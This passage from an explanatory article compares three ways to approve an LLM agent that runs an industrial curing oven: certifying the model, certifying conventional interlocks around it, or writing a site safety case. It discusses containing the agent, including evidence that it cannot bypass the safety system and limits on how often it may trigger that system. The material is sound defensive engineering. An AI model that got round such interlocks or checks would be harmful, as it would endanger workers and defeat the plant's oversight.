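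The same approach does not work for an LLM agent that supervises a whole oven, because nobody can say what a representative set of situations would be. No LLM agent appears to hold a functional safety certificate for protecting people from an industrial machine. Other certified AI safety functions are probably rare too, since the UK government expects few machines to meet the high-risk conditions. Buyers should also check what a certificate covers, because one for the chip or operating system that runs a model shows that the platform works correctly but does not show whether the model recognises a person.

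### Certifying only the conventional limits

The second option is to leave the agent uncertified and certify the interlocks, command check or safety system around it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes this arrangement as using non-AI functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

Its main advantage, which runtime assurance shares, is that the vendor can replace the model without anyone repeating the assessment. The plant can also use existing standards, assessors and products. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before using AI, as one clearly does for a temperature limit.

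The agent can still lower a safety system's rating indirectly, by triggering it too often. The oven's system qualified for SIL 2 on the assumption that it would have to act no more than once a year. If the agent triggers it once a month by driving the oven to 210 °C, the system has to meet the limits on dangerous failures per hour instead, and its rate of one in 900,000 hours qualifies only for SIL 1. The plant should count how often the agent triggers the system and withdraw the agent's write access if it does so more than once a year.

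Conventional limits protect only against dangers that engineers can define and sensors can measure, so the plant still has to test its panels even with a good certificate.

### Approving one installation through a safety case

The third option is to approve the agent for one use at one site. The plant writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent reviewer then looks for weaknesses in it. Offshore oil and gas operators in the UK have had to produce safety cases since the 1990s, after the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform disaster.

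For the oven, the main claim might be that the agent exposes workers to no more risk than manual operation did. The plant would divide this claim into smaller ones that someone can check.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot change or bypass the safety system | Wiring diagrams; failed attempts to reach it from the agent's server |
| Every permitted combination of temperature and belt speed is safe for workers with each approved panel | Oven tests, including the thickest panel at the highest temperature and lowest speed |
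| The safety system cuts the heater power when needed | SIL 2 certificate; yearly test results; count of how often it acts |
| Operators can take over in time | Timed drills on every shift |
| The plant will notice when a claim stops being true | Automatic loss of write access after a new resin, panel design or model version |

The strongest argument for a safety case is that it can include facts about a particular site that a general certificate has to leave out. A vendor that wants approval for every oven has to consider every resin and layout. The panel plant has only a few products and one oven, and it can keep people away from the exit while an unfamiliar batch comes through. Evidence too weak to support a SIL claim, such as 14 successful test runs, can still support a modest claim about how the agent handles ordinary work.

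The flexibility of a safety case is also a weakness, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an independent review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. Whoever reviews a safety case therefore needs enough independence and technical knowledge to reject it. Approval at one plant also does not carry over to another, and a safety case cannot replace assessment by a notified body where the law requires it.

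| Route | What someone approves | After a model update | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the AI | The model's safety function | Assess the changed function again | Narrow tasks, such as detecting people |
| Certify the limits | Conventional protection around the agent | Certificate stays valid if the demands on it do not increase | Dangers that sensors can measure |
| Safety case | One agent, machine and use | Review every claim that depends on the model | Sites with few products and stable conditions |

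The routes can be combined, and for the oven the second and third work best together. The certified safety system would prevent a fire even if the agent behaved as badly as possible, so the safety case would not need a failure rate for the model. The safety case would still need to cover lesser dangers below 210 °C, such as the thick panel that smoked at 185 °C and burned a worker.
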